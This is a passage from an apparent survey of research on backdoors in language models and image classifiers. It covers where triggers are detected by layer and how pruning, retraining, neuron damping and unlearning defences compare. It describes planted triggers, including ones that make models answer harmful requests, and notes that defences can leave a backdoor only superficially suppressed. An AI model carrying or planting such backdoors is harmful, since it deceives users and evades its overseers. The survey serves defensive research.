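which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets together. For two sets of ten heads with x in common, it equals x / (20 − x). Between trigger heads and language heads, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets would have an expected index below 0.01.

The same language heads also stood out for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger. The backdoor therefore seems to use heads that the models already had for choosing their output language. The evidence that it depends on these heads is mixed. Removing the shared heads made German continuations much less likely but hardly affected French ones in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models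 several ways of producing French.

The trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the 8B network. Three that are also used for French without the trigger are in layers 27 and 30, at relative depths of about 0.84 and 0.94, while the trigger signal forms by about 0.125. The depths differ because the two methods measure different things. Patching a layer at the last trigger token shows by which layer the assembled signal has reached that token. Patching one head shows how much that head alone can raise the probability of a French word, which favours heads near the output that write "French" directly. If many early heads each contribute a little to detecting the trigger, none of them will show a large effect when patched alone.

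### The French trigger in the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues found that the early attention heads in the 8B model process the trigger jointly. They studied only the nine-token French trigger, using 100 prompts with five random corruptions each. When they patched only the last position, recovery rose gradually, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. They conclude that attention assembles the trigger in layers 3 to 7. No head in layers 3 to 6 accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest heads together accounted for 20% to 25%.

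The model appears to assemble each word of the trigger from its tokens in order and then add up the words in almost any order. With the trigger's nine tokens in random order, only 12% of prompts favoured French over English, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Rearranging its three words mattered much less: four of the five rearrangements worked at least 96% of the time, close to the original's 98.9%, and only the complete reversal fell to 69.8%. A rearranged phrase would therefore make a poor false trigger in this model, since it usually activates the backdoor.

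Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position, but the model's representation there doesn't resemble that of French text. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish French from English text. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers. The probability rose to about 1 only at the last layer. Like the internal classifiers of Kaya and colleagues, these probes show whether the prediction has switched, not whether the trigger is present.

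The conversion to French happens mainly in the MLP of the last layer, which accounts for about 62% of the effect (standard deviation 8 points). The attention in layer 17 accounts for another 22%, but this varied a lot between prompts, and removing it in preliminary tests didn't reliably stop the backdoor. Layer 17 also contains one of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both French and German triggers. They also found strong heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas here no other part of the middle layers makes a clear positive contribution. The two studies used different corruptions and measures of French output, which may explain the difference.

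The whole circuit works much like the four-layer cat-and-dog network, which also detects its trigger early and uses it only at the end.

#### What the middle layers hide

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French, but they caution that there was no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to in layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to see. They estimated the direction by subtracting each English sentence's activations from those of its French translation and averaging the 30 differences, which pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5.

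The probes have a similar weakness because they learned from only 60 sentences, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers. They may have found a direction that works for ordinary French sentences but misses other signs of the language. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a defender who looks for French-like activations in the middle layers would probably miss this trigger, but it doesn't show that the trigger is undetectable there.

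#### A bottleneck at the last position

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the signal depends on the last position by replacing the residual stream there with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. This eliminated the French output whichever layer they replaced it at. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting any other trigger token had almost no effect. They conclude that the trigger's entire effect passes through the last position.

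The result in the last layers is unsurprising, because corrupting the vector that produces the next token should disrupt almost any behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues note that this corruption can make the output nonsensical. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because attention in later layers could in principle read the trigger again from its original tokens. Evidently, it recovers little of the signal.

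The choice of corruption also affects the measured depth. In six of ten test cases, random noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other meaningless text instead of English. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, patching the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise but 47% with ordinary words, probably because the noise also damaged tokens that later attention heads still needed. They say the steepest rise, at layers 4 and 5, doesn't depend on the method. But if nearly half the effect is already recoverable at layer 3, the midpoint of the assembly is closer to layer 3 than the noise experiment suggests.

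### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break the activations of the 1B and 8B models into smaller parts. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … ,

where each d_j is a fixed direction called a feature, h_j says how active the feature is on this input, and b is an offset. Training keeps almost all the h_j at zero for any one token, so that each feature has a chance of standing for something specific.

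To find features for the trigger, the study compared activations at the last trigger token with activations on ordinary text and on requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests help to rule out features that respond to any switch of language. It scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's responses that were to triggers) and recall (the share of triggers it responded to):

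F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Two interventions then tested whether the features control the output. Ablation set the best-scoring features, up to ten, to zero on triggered prompts. Steering added one feature's direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger. The measure for both was how many of 100 continuations were in the target language.

The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model from SAEs trained on data with extra examples of the trigger. Different columns can come from different SAEs, because the study trained several for each part of the network.

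| Trigger | Part of the layer | Best F1 | Continuations switched by steering, % | Largest drop from ablation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89 | 79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0 | 92 |

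Every part of the layer had a feature that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream controlled the output. In the best French SAE, ablation reduced the share of triggered continuations that were in French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to 0%. This fits the account of Kulumba and colleagues, in which the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15 and that layer's attention and MLP add little to it. Removing a copy of the signal from one layer's MLP output doesn't remove the signal already accumulated in the residual stream.

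Control also depended heavily on which SAE was used. A second residual-stream SAE at the same layer, with four times as many features, had an F1 of 0.998 for French but could steer only 4% of prompts. Two others stopped the model from switching to French even before any feature was removed, because their approximation of the activations had lost the signal, so the study excluded them from the ablation results. The 89% is thus the best result from a small search, and a failed search at another layer would be weak evidence that the signal is absent there.

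#### The last layer and the 1B model

At layer 31, the last layer, the SAE's best French feature responded to 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its responses were to triggers, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words. Steering with the selected features switched at most 3% of prompts, and ablating all of them raised the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%. The features seem to reflect the choice of French after the model has made it.

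A popular way to find important features is to multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which gives a quick estimate of the effect of ablating the feature. By this measure, the three candidate features at layer 31 were among the 20 most important on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. An experimenter who relied on gradients alone would have wrongly concluded that the features controlling the backdoor were in the last layer.

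In the 1B model, the German trigger again behaved differently from the French one. With one SAE trained per layer, ablation reduced French output by at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8, but the largest drop for German was 68 points, at layer 11. In a separate set of SAEs, a feature at layer 8 detected the German trigger with an F1 of 0.85, but the largest drop from ablation at that layer was only 4 points. At layer 12, the best F1 was 0.25 and the drop was 86 points. Lasnier and colleagues saw the German signal reach the last trigger token, the one the SAE study examined, at about this layer. In earlier layers, a feature at this token may detect the end of the phrase while the German signal is still elsewhere.

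The failure to steer the 8B model into German is harder to explain. The study points out that German made up less than 1% of the training mixture. But one German feature at layer 15, from SAEs trained on text without triggers, steered 93% of prompts into German, so the model can evidently switch to German from that layer. Perhaps the features chosen for detecting the trigger carry only part of what the model needs to switch.

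### Backdoor Attribution and the late attention heads

Other work has attributed backdoors in language models to particular attention heads, some close to the output. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three backdoors each. One made the model label world news as sports when the text contained a trigger sentence. Another made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

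In one study, probes at the last token distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. This is plausible, since a single attention layer can carry information about an unusual word to the last position. The negative examples were ordinary prompts without a false trigger, so the accuracy shows only that some sign of the trigger had reached that position.

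To find the heads responsible, they patched each head's average output on triggered prompts into runs on clean prompts. If y' is the attacker's answer and |y'| its number of tokens, the score of a head is

P(y' with the patch)^(1/|y'|) − P(y' without it)^(1/|y'|).

The exponent converts the probability of the whole answer into an average probability per token. If a patch raises this average from 0.30 to 0.50, the head scores 0.20. In Llama-2, head 31 of layer 30 scored about 0.20 for the refusal backdoor. The model has 32 layers, so this head is at a relative depth of 0.94.

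This score measures how strongly a head promotes the attacker's answer, so it has the same bias towards the output stage as single-head patching in Gaperon. A head that only recognizes "2024" and passes a weak signal to later layers would score low, even if the backdoor couldn't work without it.

Yu and colleagues then set the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The table shows the ASR, in percent, before and after this change.

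| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | News label | 100.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 100.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | 75.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News label | 91.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | 78.9 | 54.3 |

Removing about 3% of the attention heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90% for only two of the six backdoors, though the abstract states this as a general result. Either the other backdoors use more heads, or much of their effect passes through the MLPs, which this experiment did not change.

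*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that replacing one head's attention pattern with an even average over the preceding tokens, in layers it identified as critical, lowered the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon-8B, no single head in the layers that assemble the trigger had nearly as large an effect. The number of heads involved may vary a great deal from one backdoor to another.

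#### One vector, added or subtracted

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring attention heads into a "backdoor vector" and added it to the residual stream at the last token. In Llama-2, adding it at layer 5 to harmful requests without the trigger raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 85.2%. Subtracting it at layer 16 from triggered requests lowered the ASR from 75.8% to 0.4%. Vectors built from random heads had little effect. Adding or subtracting the backdoor vector from about layer 27 onwards also had little effect, and they conclude that it represents early-to-middle features.

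The same paper finds a strong head in layer 30 and a control signal that no longer works after layer 27. The vector sums the outputs of heads from different layers, so its depth is hard to define. An added vector stays in the residual stream and reaches all later layers, so the experiment mostly shows how late the signal can be added and still work. That point comes before the final layers, as expected if the model needs several more layers to turn the signal into an answer. The best layer for subtraction is an even less reliable guide to where the heads write the signal, because a vector subtracted at layer 5 could cancel what a head writes at layer 10.

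A reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the refusal experiment on both models and found that the best layer depends heavily on how success is measured. When success meant that the model no longer gave the attacker's exact refusal, the best layer for subtracting the vector in Llama-2 was layer 20. But 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that", a slightly different refusal that this measure counted as a cure. When success meant a good answer, the best layer was 11, which produced ten times as many good answers as layer 20. The apparent depth moved from about 0.63 to 0.34 with the same model and vector. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, and a manual check of 280 of them put its estimated accuracy at 95.4%.

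### An early-layer result in small models

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and three-layer toy models to produce toxic or negative text after a trigger. They attribute the backdoor mainly to the MLPs in early layers, together with the token embeddings.

The toy models learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. A trigger word, itself positive, switches the sequence to negative. Lamparth and Reuel replaced one part of a toy model at a time with its average output on inputs without the trigger, then measured the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words. Replacing any of the three MLPs reduced this share to zero, from 35% in the simpler model and 23% in the other. Replacing the attention in layer 2 increased it.

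They also used the logit lens, which converts the output of a component inside the model into scores for the next word, as if the computation ended there. The MLPs in layers 1 and 3 pushed the prediction towards negative words, with layer 1's having the strongest effect. Patching was inconclusive because most patches destroyed nearly all the negative output.

These tests can't establish whether the early MLPs detect the trigger and the later ones produce the output, or the reverse. All three MLPs were necessary in the toy models, and the first layer already pushed towards the attacker's output. An early role for MLPs is unsurprising, though, because the toy models' test inputs had two words and the trigger came second, where the model makes its prediction. Attention didn't have to move any information, and an MLP could map the trigger's embedding directly to "negative". By contrast, the Latin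 phrase in Gaperon has nine tokens, and only attention can combine them.

When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs while planting the backdoor, the toy models still learned a weak version of it, but training took 50% longer and the output was 60% less negative. The other parts of the models can evidently learn some of the task when the MLPs are frozen.

Studies disagree about depth mostly because they measure different steps. Gaperon-8B assembles the trigger in early layers and converts to French in the final ones, and head scores based on the output find the later heads. The early-MLP result comes from models in which the two steps can happen at almost the same depth. There may still be real differences between backdoors, but researchers would have to apply the same test to each model to find them.

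### How far the Gaperon results generalize

The three Gaperon studies come from the same research group in Paris, and the later ones built on the earlier ones. *LLM Forensics* examined the last trigger token because of the earlier patching results, so its success there isn't fully independent confirmation. The fullest account covers one French trigger in one 8B model. Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with the German trigger, and the SAE study did not produce reliable SAEs for the 24B model.

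Apertus, another openly released family of language models, could have provided a comparison because its developers also planted a language-switching trigger during pretraining. But *LLM Forensics* reports that the trigger didn't work reliably in preliminary tests, possibly because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

Early assembly of a fixed trigger phrase is the finding most likely to hold in other models, because a transformer needs only one or two attention layers to combine neighbouring tokens. The TrojAI probes mostly levelled off after layer 4, which is also consistent with the range of layers 3 to 7 in Gaperon-8B.

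The final step probably depends more on what the attacker wants. The last MLP can produce French words by raising the scores of certain tokens, but writing insecure code, as the sleeper agents do, requires the model to plan an answer over many tokens. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use the model's existing components. *LLM Forensics* expects the division into detecting, carrying and output features to transfer to other backdoors, but not the particular layers or positions.

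Some triggers do not depend on particular tokens. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) activates once the input exceeds a certain number of tokens. In a conventional backdoor with the trigger "cf", the estimated contributions of each token to the output were clearly concentrated on that word. With the length trigger, they were spread over the region around and after the threshold. There is therefore no obvious starting point for a patching experiment that follows the signal from a few trigger tokens to the last position.

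The position of the trigger also limits what the Gaperon results can show. In all three studies, the Latin phrase comes at the end of the prompt, so the last trigger token is also the output position, and the model assembles the phrase and produces the result in the same place. If the phrase came at the start of a long prompt, followed by ordinary English, the model would have to store the signal and retrieve it later, perhaps through attention in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues' "Current year: 2024" trigger is placed this way, but they didn't patch the token positions between the trigger and the output.

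## What depth implies for removing a backdoor layer by layer

In Gaperon-8B, early layers detect the trigger, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last layer produces the French output. A defender could bring the attack success rate close to zero by breaking the backdoor at any of these stages, but each choice risks damaging different abilities on clean inputs and leaves different parts of the backdoor in the weights.

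### Detector, path and output stage

In the four-layer cat-and-dog network, a defender could delete the square unit in layer 1, cut the copy between layers 2 and 3, or set the weight of 5 in layer 4 to zero. After any of these edits, the network labels the triggered cat as a cat. But the edit in layer 1 stops any sign of the square from reaching the later layers, while the edit in layer 4 leaves layers 1 to 3 responding to the square as before, so all of the backdoor except that one weight remains in the network.

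Editing the detector thus removes the most, provided the network has a separate detector to delete. The classifiers of Abad and colleagues had none, because filters trained on ordinary photographs already passed the square on to later layers, and deleting those filters would damage the network's processing of other images. In Gaperon-8B, many attention heads detect the trigger together, so there is no small part to cut out. Later layers also depend on the early ones, so damage to early layers affects the rest of the network. When *Suppression Is Not Erasure* edited only the early or middle layers of a backdoored language model, the model became more likely to give the attacker's response to clean inputs.

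The path from the trigger detector to the output is a better target if it is narrow. Karayalçin and colleagues could disable nearly all their backdoors in vision transformers by removing a single direction from the weights. But in another network, the corresponding direction could carry information about clean inputs. Cutting the path at one layer also leaves the detector below it working, and attention heads above the cut may read the trigger again from its original tokens.

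The output stage is the easiest to find because it directly raises the score of the attacker's answer, but clean inputs need it too. A classifier can't drop the class "dog" to stop triggered cat images from being labeled as dogs. In Gaperon, some of the heads that respond to the trigger also choose the output language when the trigger is absent. Defenders therefore usually retrain the output stage or, as with early exits, skip it. Both approaches leave the trigger detector and the path from it to the output stage in the network.

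### Pruning the last convolutional layer

Fine-pruning, one of the first defences, deletes neurons near the end of the network. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on the earlier finding that some neurons respond to a trigger and stay dormant on clean inputs. They recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then deleted neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. They chose this layer because later convolutional layers encode the features learned earlier in a sparse form, so deleting a neuron there changes the network's behaviour more than deleting one in an earlier layer.

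The first neurons pruned responded to nothing, so neither accuracy nor the attack success rate (ASR) changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and pruning them made the ASR fall sharply. After that, pruning removed neurons needed to classify clean inputs.

| Task | ASR before pruning, % | ASR after pruning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, sunglasses as trigger | 99 | 0 |
| Spoken digits, noise as trigger | 77 | 13 |
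| Traffic signs, Post-it note as trigger | 98 | 35 |

Any wrong label counts as a success for the sign attack, so its ASR is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. An ASR of 35% means the pruned network still classified triggered signs correctly only about 65% as often as clean signs.

The attack success rate collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, or 174 to 210 filters in a layer of 256. The defender can't measure this rate without the trigger, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

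An attacker who controls training can defeat pruning by making the backdoor and the clean task use the same neurons. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and pruning alone failed against it. In the best cases, pruning followed by a short round of training on clean data reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

Pruning and fine-tuning complement each other because pruning can remove weights that matter only when the trigger is present, while fine-tuning on clean data has little effect on them. In the cat-and-dog network, the gradient for the weight of 5 is the error in the dog score multiplied by the activation of the square unit. That activation is 0 on every clean picture, so the gradient is 0 and the weight stays at 5. Pruning deletes the square unit. If the attacker has merged that unit with one that clean pictures activate, pruning leaves it in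 place, but fine-tuning can now change its weights.

### Retraining or replacing the classifier head

The simplest single-layer remedy is to retrain the head, the last linear layer. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tried this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets patch, Blended, SSBA and a clean-label attack at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

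When at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, or 5% for the clean-label attack, retraining the head on clean images reduced the ASR to below 5% for all four attacks and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower poisoning rates, both head retraining and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network failed.

Min and colleagues then tried two variants with a new, randomly initialized head. In one, they trained the whole network, and in the other, they froze the new head and trained only the layers below it. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

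| What they trained on clean images | ASR, % | Clean accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Head only | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Whole network | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| Whole network, with a new head | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| Everything below a new, frozen head | 15.1 | 91.8 |

To explain why retraining only the head fails, Min and colleagues use t-SNE to plot the features just below the head for the Blended attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images are separate from clean images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups are mixed together. If a triggered ship image has the same features as a clean airplane image, no head can give them different labels.

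They don't explain why the features separate only at high rates. One possible reason is that about half of the images with the target label carry the trigger at 10%, but only about a tenth do at 1%, so learning separate features for them may reduce the training loss less at the lower rate.

The depth at which triggered images switch to the target class therefore limits what a late repair can do. If their features are already grouped with those of the target class below the head, the defender has to change the layers below. Freezing a randomly initialized head forces this change, because those layers must rearrange their features until the head classifies clean images correctly. Triggered images are then no longer classified as the target class, unless their features happen to move with those of the target class.

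A backdoor sometimes survives when the head is frozen at random weights. Against the clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, this method left an attack success rate of 65.0%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 2.9 points on average, because an untrained head is a poor one to keep.

Feature shift tuning, the method that Min and colleagues finally propose, replaces the frozen head with a penalty. It starts from a random head and trains the whole network to minimize

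L + α ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ held fixed,

where L is the usual loss on clean images, w the weights of the new head, w_old those of the backdoored head, and α the strength of the penalty. The product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is largest when the two heads point the same way, so training turns the new head away from the old one, and the features have to follow. Without the fixed length, training could lower the penalty forever just by making w longer in the opposite direction. Min and colleagues report stable results with ten epochs of tuning and as few as 50 clean images.

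These results are compatible with those of Zhuang and colleagues, who found that the final linear layer was critical for patch backdoors in ResNet-18. They replaced that layer with one from a clean network, so the replacement had never been fitted to the backdoored features. Someone who has only the backdoored network must fit a new final layer to features in which triggered images may already look like the target class.

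### Correcting a third of a language model at a time

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* also compares edits at different depths of Gemma-2B, whose backdoors appear only when someone rounds its weights. If W is a weight and Q(W) its rounded value, the rounding shifts it by δ = Q(W) − W. The defence moves the weight the other way before rounding:

W′ = W − αδ.

With a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.36 rounds to 0.4, so δ is 0.04. At α = 0.4, the corrected weight is 0.344, which rounds to 0.3.

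*Quantization as a Malicious Task* applied this correction to one group of blocks at a time: 1 to 6, 7 to 12 or 13 to 18. The ASR dropped sharply at an α of about 0.4 for the early and middle blocks but fell gradually for the late blocks. The paper then raised α to 4.0 for the late blocks and found the strongest suppression there. It concludes that attackers tend to place their decision rules in late layers, where changes alter the output without disturbing general language understanding.

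The late blocks needed a correction about ten times as strong as the early and middle blocks did. At the strength that worked for the early and middle blocks, they were the worst choice. On an even grid, a corrected weight rounds to a new value if (1 + α)|δ| exceeds half the grid spacing. If the rounding errors δ are spread evenly, a share α/(1 + α) of the weights changes, which is 29% at α = 0.4 and 80% at α = 4.0. An edit that changes four fifths of the rounded weights in a third of the model might suppress many behaviours besides the backdoor. The block-by-block results give only the ASR, so they don't show whether it did.

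The sharp drops from correcting either the early or the middle blocks suggest that the backdoor runs through both in series, so correcting one group is enough to break it. If each group held a complete copy of the backdoor, correcting one would have changed little. But this backdoor responds to rounding rather than to something in the text, so the experiment doesn't show where a language model would detect an input trigger.

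Correcting all the blocks together worked at low strength. In one test, the attacker's keyword appeared in 92.9% of the compressed model's answers, and the correction reduced this to 0.07%, the same rate as before compression. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 39.3% to 38.2%.

### Freezing layers before an attack

Defenders who expect poisoned data can protect chosen layers in advance, as the honeypot does in a different way by absorbing the backdoor at layer 1. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* chooses its layers without any knowledge of the trigger. It computes the CKA similarity between each layer l and its k neighbours on either side,

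s_l = (1 / 2k) Σ CKA(layer l, layer l + j), for j from −k to k except 0,

and freezes the five layers with the lowest s_l, where the model's representation changes fastest. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifts most between layers 8 and 14 of 32, a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.44.

The attack fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 107 harmful requests. Half ended in a made-up three-word phrase and came with harmful answers, and the others came with refusals. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated fully harmful.

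| Model | All layers trained | Five high-similarity layers frozen | Five low-similarity layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing five layers from the opposite end of the CKA ranking halved the attack success rate, so part of the effect comes from training fewer layers. Freezing the layers chosen by CKA halved it again. In Phi-3-mini, the choice of layers mattered less, and the backdoor still worked in more than 40% of cases.

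Freezing these fast-learning layers would probably also make it harder for the model to learn legitimate material. The selection rule worked well in models already tuned to follow instructions, where a low s_l predicted which layers further training would change most. In the untuned Llama-2-7B, the correlation was weak and its sign varied between data sets. If a model already has a backdoor, freezing these layers would preserve any part of it they contain.

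### Damping a few neurons in every layer

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* avoids choosing a layer. Its method has four steps:

1. Search for short token sequences that, placed before harmful requests, make the model respond as it does to benign ones. The search starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens with the help of gradients.
2. For every neuron in every layer's MLP, compute the average activation on requests with such a sequence, A_trig, and on benign and harmful requests without one, A_normal.
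3. Mark neurons whose activation rises by more than η and by more than a share λ of its normal value. In two of the MLP's three weight matrices, also mark neurons whose activation changes sign by a margin of more than η.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a small damping factor.

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 3 to 4.2 exceeds both limits (a rise of 1.2, or 40%) and is damped. A neuron that rises from 8 to 9.5 exceeds η but not λ, since the rise is only 19% of its normal value, so it is left unchanged. The paper gives the damping factor as 0.01 in its settings and 0.1 in its ablation study. When the factor was too small, the models lost much of their general ability.

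The method touches about 0.1% of the neurons. The table gives the ASR, in percent, averaged over four attacks.

| Model | No defence | Damping, tested with found triggers | Damping, tested with original triggers | Safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average of five models | 65.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

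On Qwen2.5, ordinary safety fine-tuning worked about as well as damping, so selecting neurons mattered mainly for other models. The damped models kept about 97% of their performance on conversation and coding tests.

The found triggers looked like garbled text and had almost nothing in common with the original ones, yet they worked nearly as often. They may activate the same backdoor, or they may be general jailbreaks, since the search resembles a known method for making models without backdoors answer harmful requests. Running the search on a clean copy of each model would distinguish these explanations.

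In the paper's comparison of hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests with and without the trigger look much the same at layer 1 but have separated by layer 11, so a defender might concentrate the edit on layers 2 to 11. The method instead edits the MLPs of all layers, and the paper includes no test of whether editing only the early layers would have been enough.

### What can remain after the ASR falls

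A low ASR shows that the backdoor no longer produces the attacker's output on the tested inputs. To test whether the backdoor itself was gone, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) compared each repaired network with the original backdoored network and a clean one. The repaired networks resembled the clean one in accuracy and ASR but were internally closer to the backdoored one.

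*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) defines a backdoor existence coefficient to measure how much of a backdoor remains after a defence. It first identifies the backdoor-related neurons in each layer of the backdoored network. It then measures how similar the backdoor's effect in the repaired network is to its effect in the backdoored one, normalizes this similarity, and averages it over all layers. The coefficient stayed high across a variety of defences even though the attack success rate was low, a state the paper calls superficial safety.

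The coefficient depends on the depth of a repair. A simplified version scores each layer of the cat-and-dog network 1 if it responds to the square as before and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores. Deleting the square unit in layer 1 gives 0 at every layer, so the average is 0. Cutting the weight of 5 in layer 4 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.75. Either repair reduces the ASR to zero.

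A repair confined to the last layer almost guarantees a high coefficient, because it leaves the layers below unchanged. The finding is more informative about defences that retrain or prune the whole network, where the early layers could have stopped recognizing the trigger but evidently did not. The coefficient is an average, so it doesn't show which layers still recognize the trigger. A defender also can't easily compute it, since finding the neurons related to the backdoor probably requires having the trigger.

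The critical-neuron study gives a smaller piece of evidence for the same point. After damping, the representations of harmful requests with the trigger moved away from those of benign requests starting in the middle layers, and in the last layers they approached those of harmful requests without a trigger. Before that, they followed a path distinct from both. The models had stopped obeying the trigger but still processed it differently from ordinary text.

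Some of what remains may be harmless. A clean network also responds to a white square in its early layers, and there is no reason to remove that response. The existence coefficient partly allows for this by concentrating on neurons related to the backdoor, but a low ASR with a readable trigger does not prove that a repair failed. The result is more worrying if the network keeps a strong signal that leads most of the way to the attacker's answer.

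### When one layer is enough

The case for treating a single layer is clearest when the attacker could only have put the backdoor in one layer. If someone adds a LoRA adapter at layer 21 and the defender still has the original model, removing the adapter restores every weight and removes the backdoor completely, along with any useful behaviour the adapter had learned. If the attacker changed the weights of a single layer, a defender with an untouched copy of the network can be just as certain of removing the backdoor, because comparing the two sets of weights shows exactly what changed.

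A defender without the original weights has to show that the signal can't get around the edited layer. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger's effect passes through the last position, so a cut at one layer can block it. But researchers had to use the trigger to find a cut as narrow as the one at layer 15.

In image classifiers, the critical layers varied with the trigger and the training settings, so a defender who picked the same layer as a published experiment would often miss some of them.

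Defenders need the same controls as experiments that locate a backdoor, whichever layer they edit. These include making an edit of equal size at another depth and measuring clean accuracy. For language models, defenders also have to read the answers, since a reworded refusal can be mistaken for removal of the backdoor.

The results favour light edits across many layers over a thorough repair of one. Retraining the head of a ResNet-18 hardly changed the ASR at low poisoning rates. Removing one direction throughout vision transformers, or damping a few neurons throughout language models, brought the average ASR below 7%. The comparison is only rough, because the experiments used different networks and attacks, and the last two methods needed a known or reconstructed trigger. But editing many layers avoids having to guess the backdoor's depth.

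### Choosing a layer without knowing the trigger

Defenders who lack the trigger can still measure clean inputs. Jebreel and colleagues used clean images to find the layer where images of the same class group together, which helped them detect triggered inputs. That layer is a reasonable place to look for triggered images that are still separate from the target class, but nobody has shown that it is the best layer to edit when removing a backdoor. The CKA rule for language models finds the layers that future training will change most. Defenders can use it before an attack, or afterward to estimate which layers fine-tuning probably altered.

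Localization studies conflict on which layers to target. Lamparth and Reuel traced backdoors in small language models mainly to early MLPs. According to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) found that the signs of a backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B concentrate in deeper layers and depend on how complex the trigger is.

A defender could also plant a backdoor with a known trigger and use it as a stand-in. Bouger and colleagues studied whether training a model to ignore one trigger also disables others. They tested this on six language models from three families, each with eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, express positive or negative sentiment, output a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), or write in all upper-case or all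 lower-case text.

The removal procedure was to train the whole model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Training on the same text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so simple forgetting doesn't explain this. In Gaperon-8B, whose French and German backdoors were introduced during pretraining, removing either one disabled the other.

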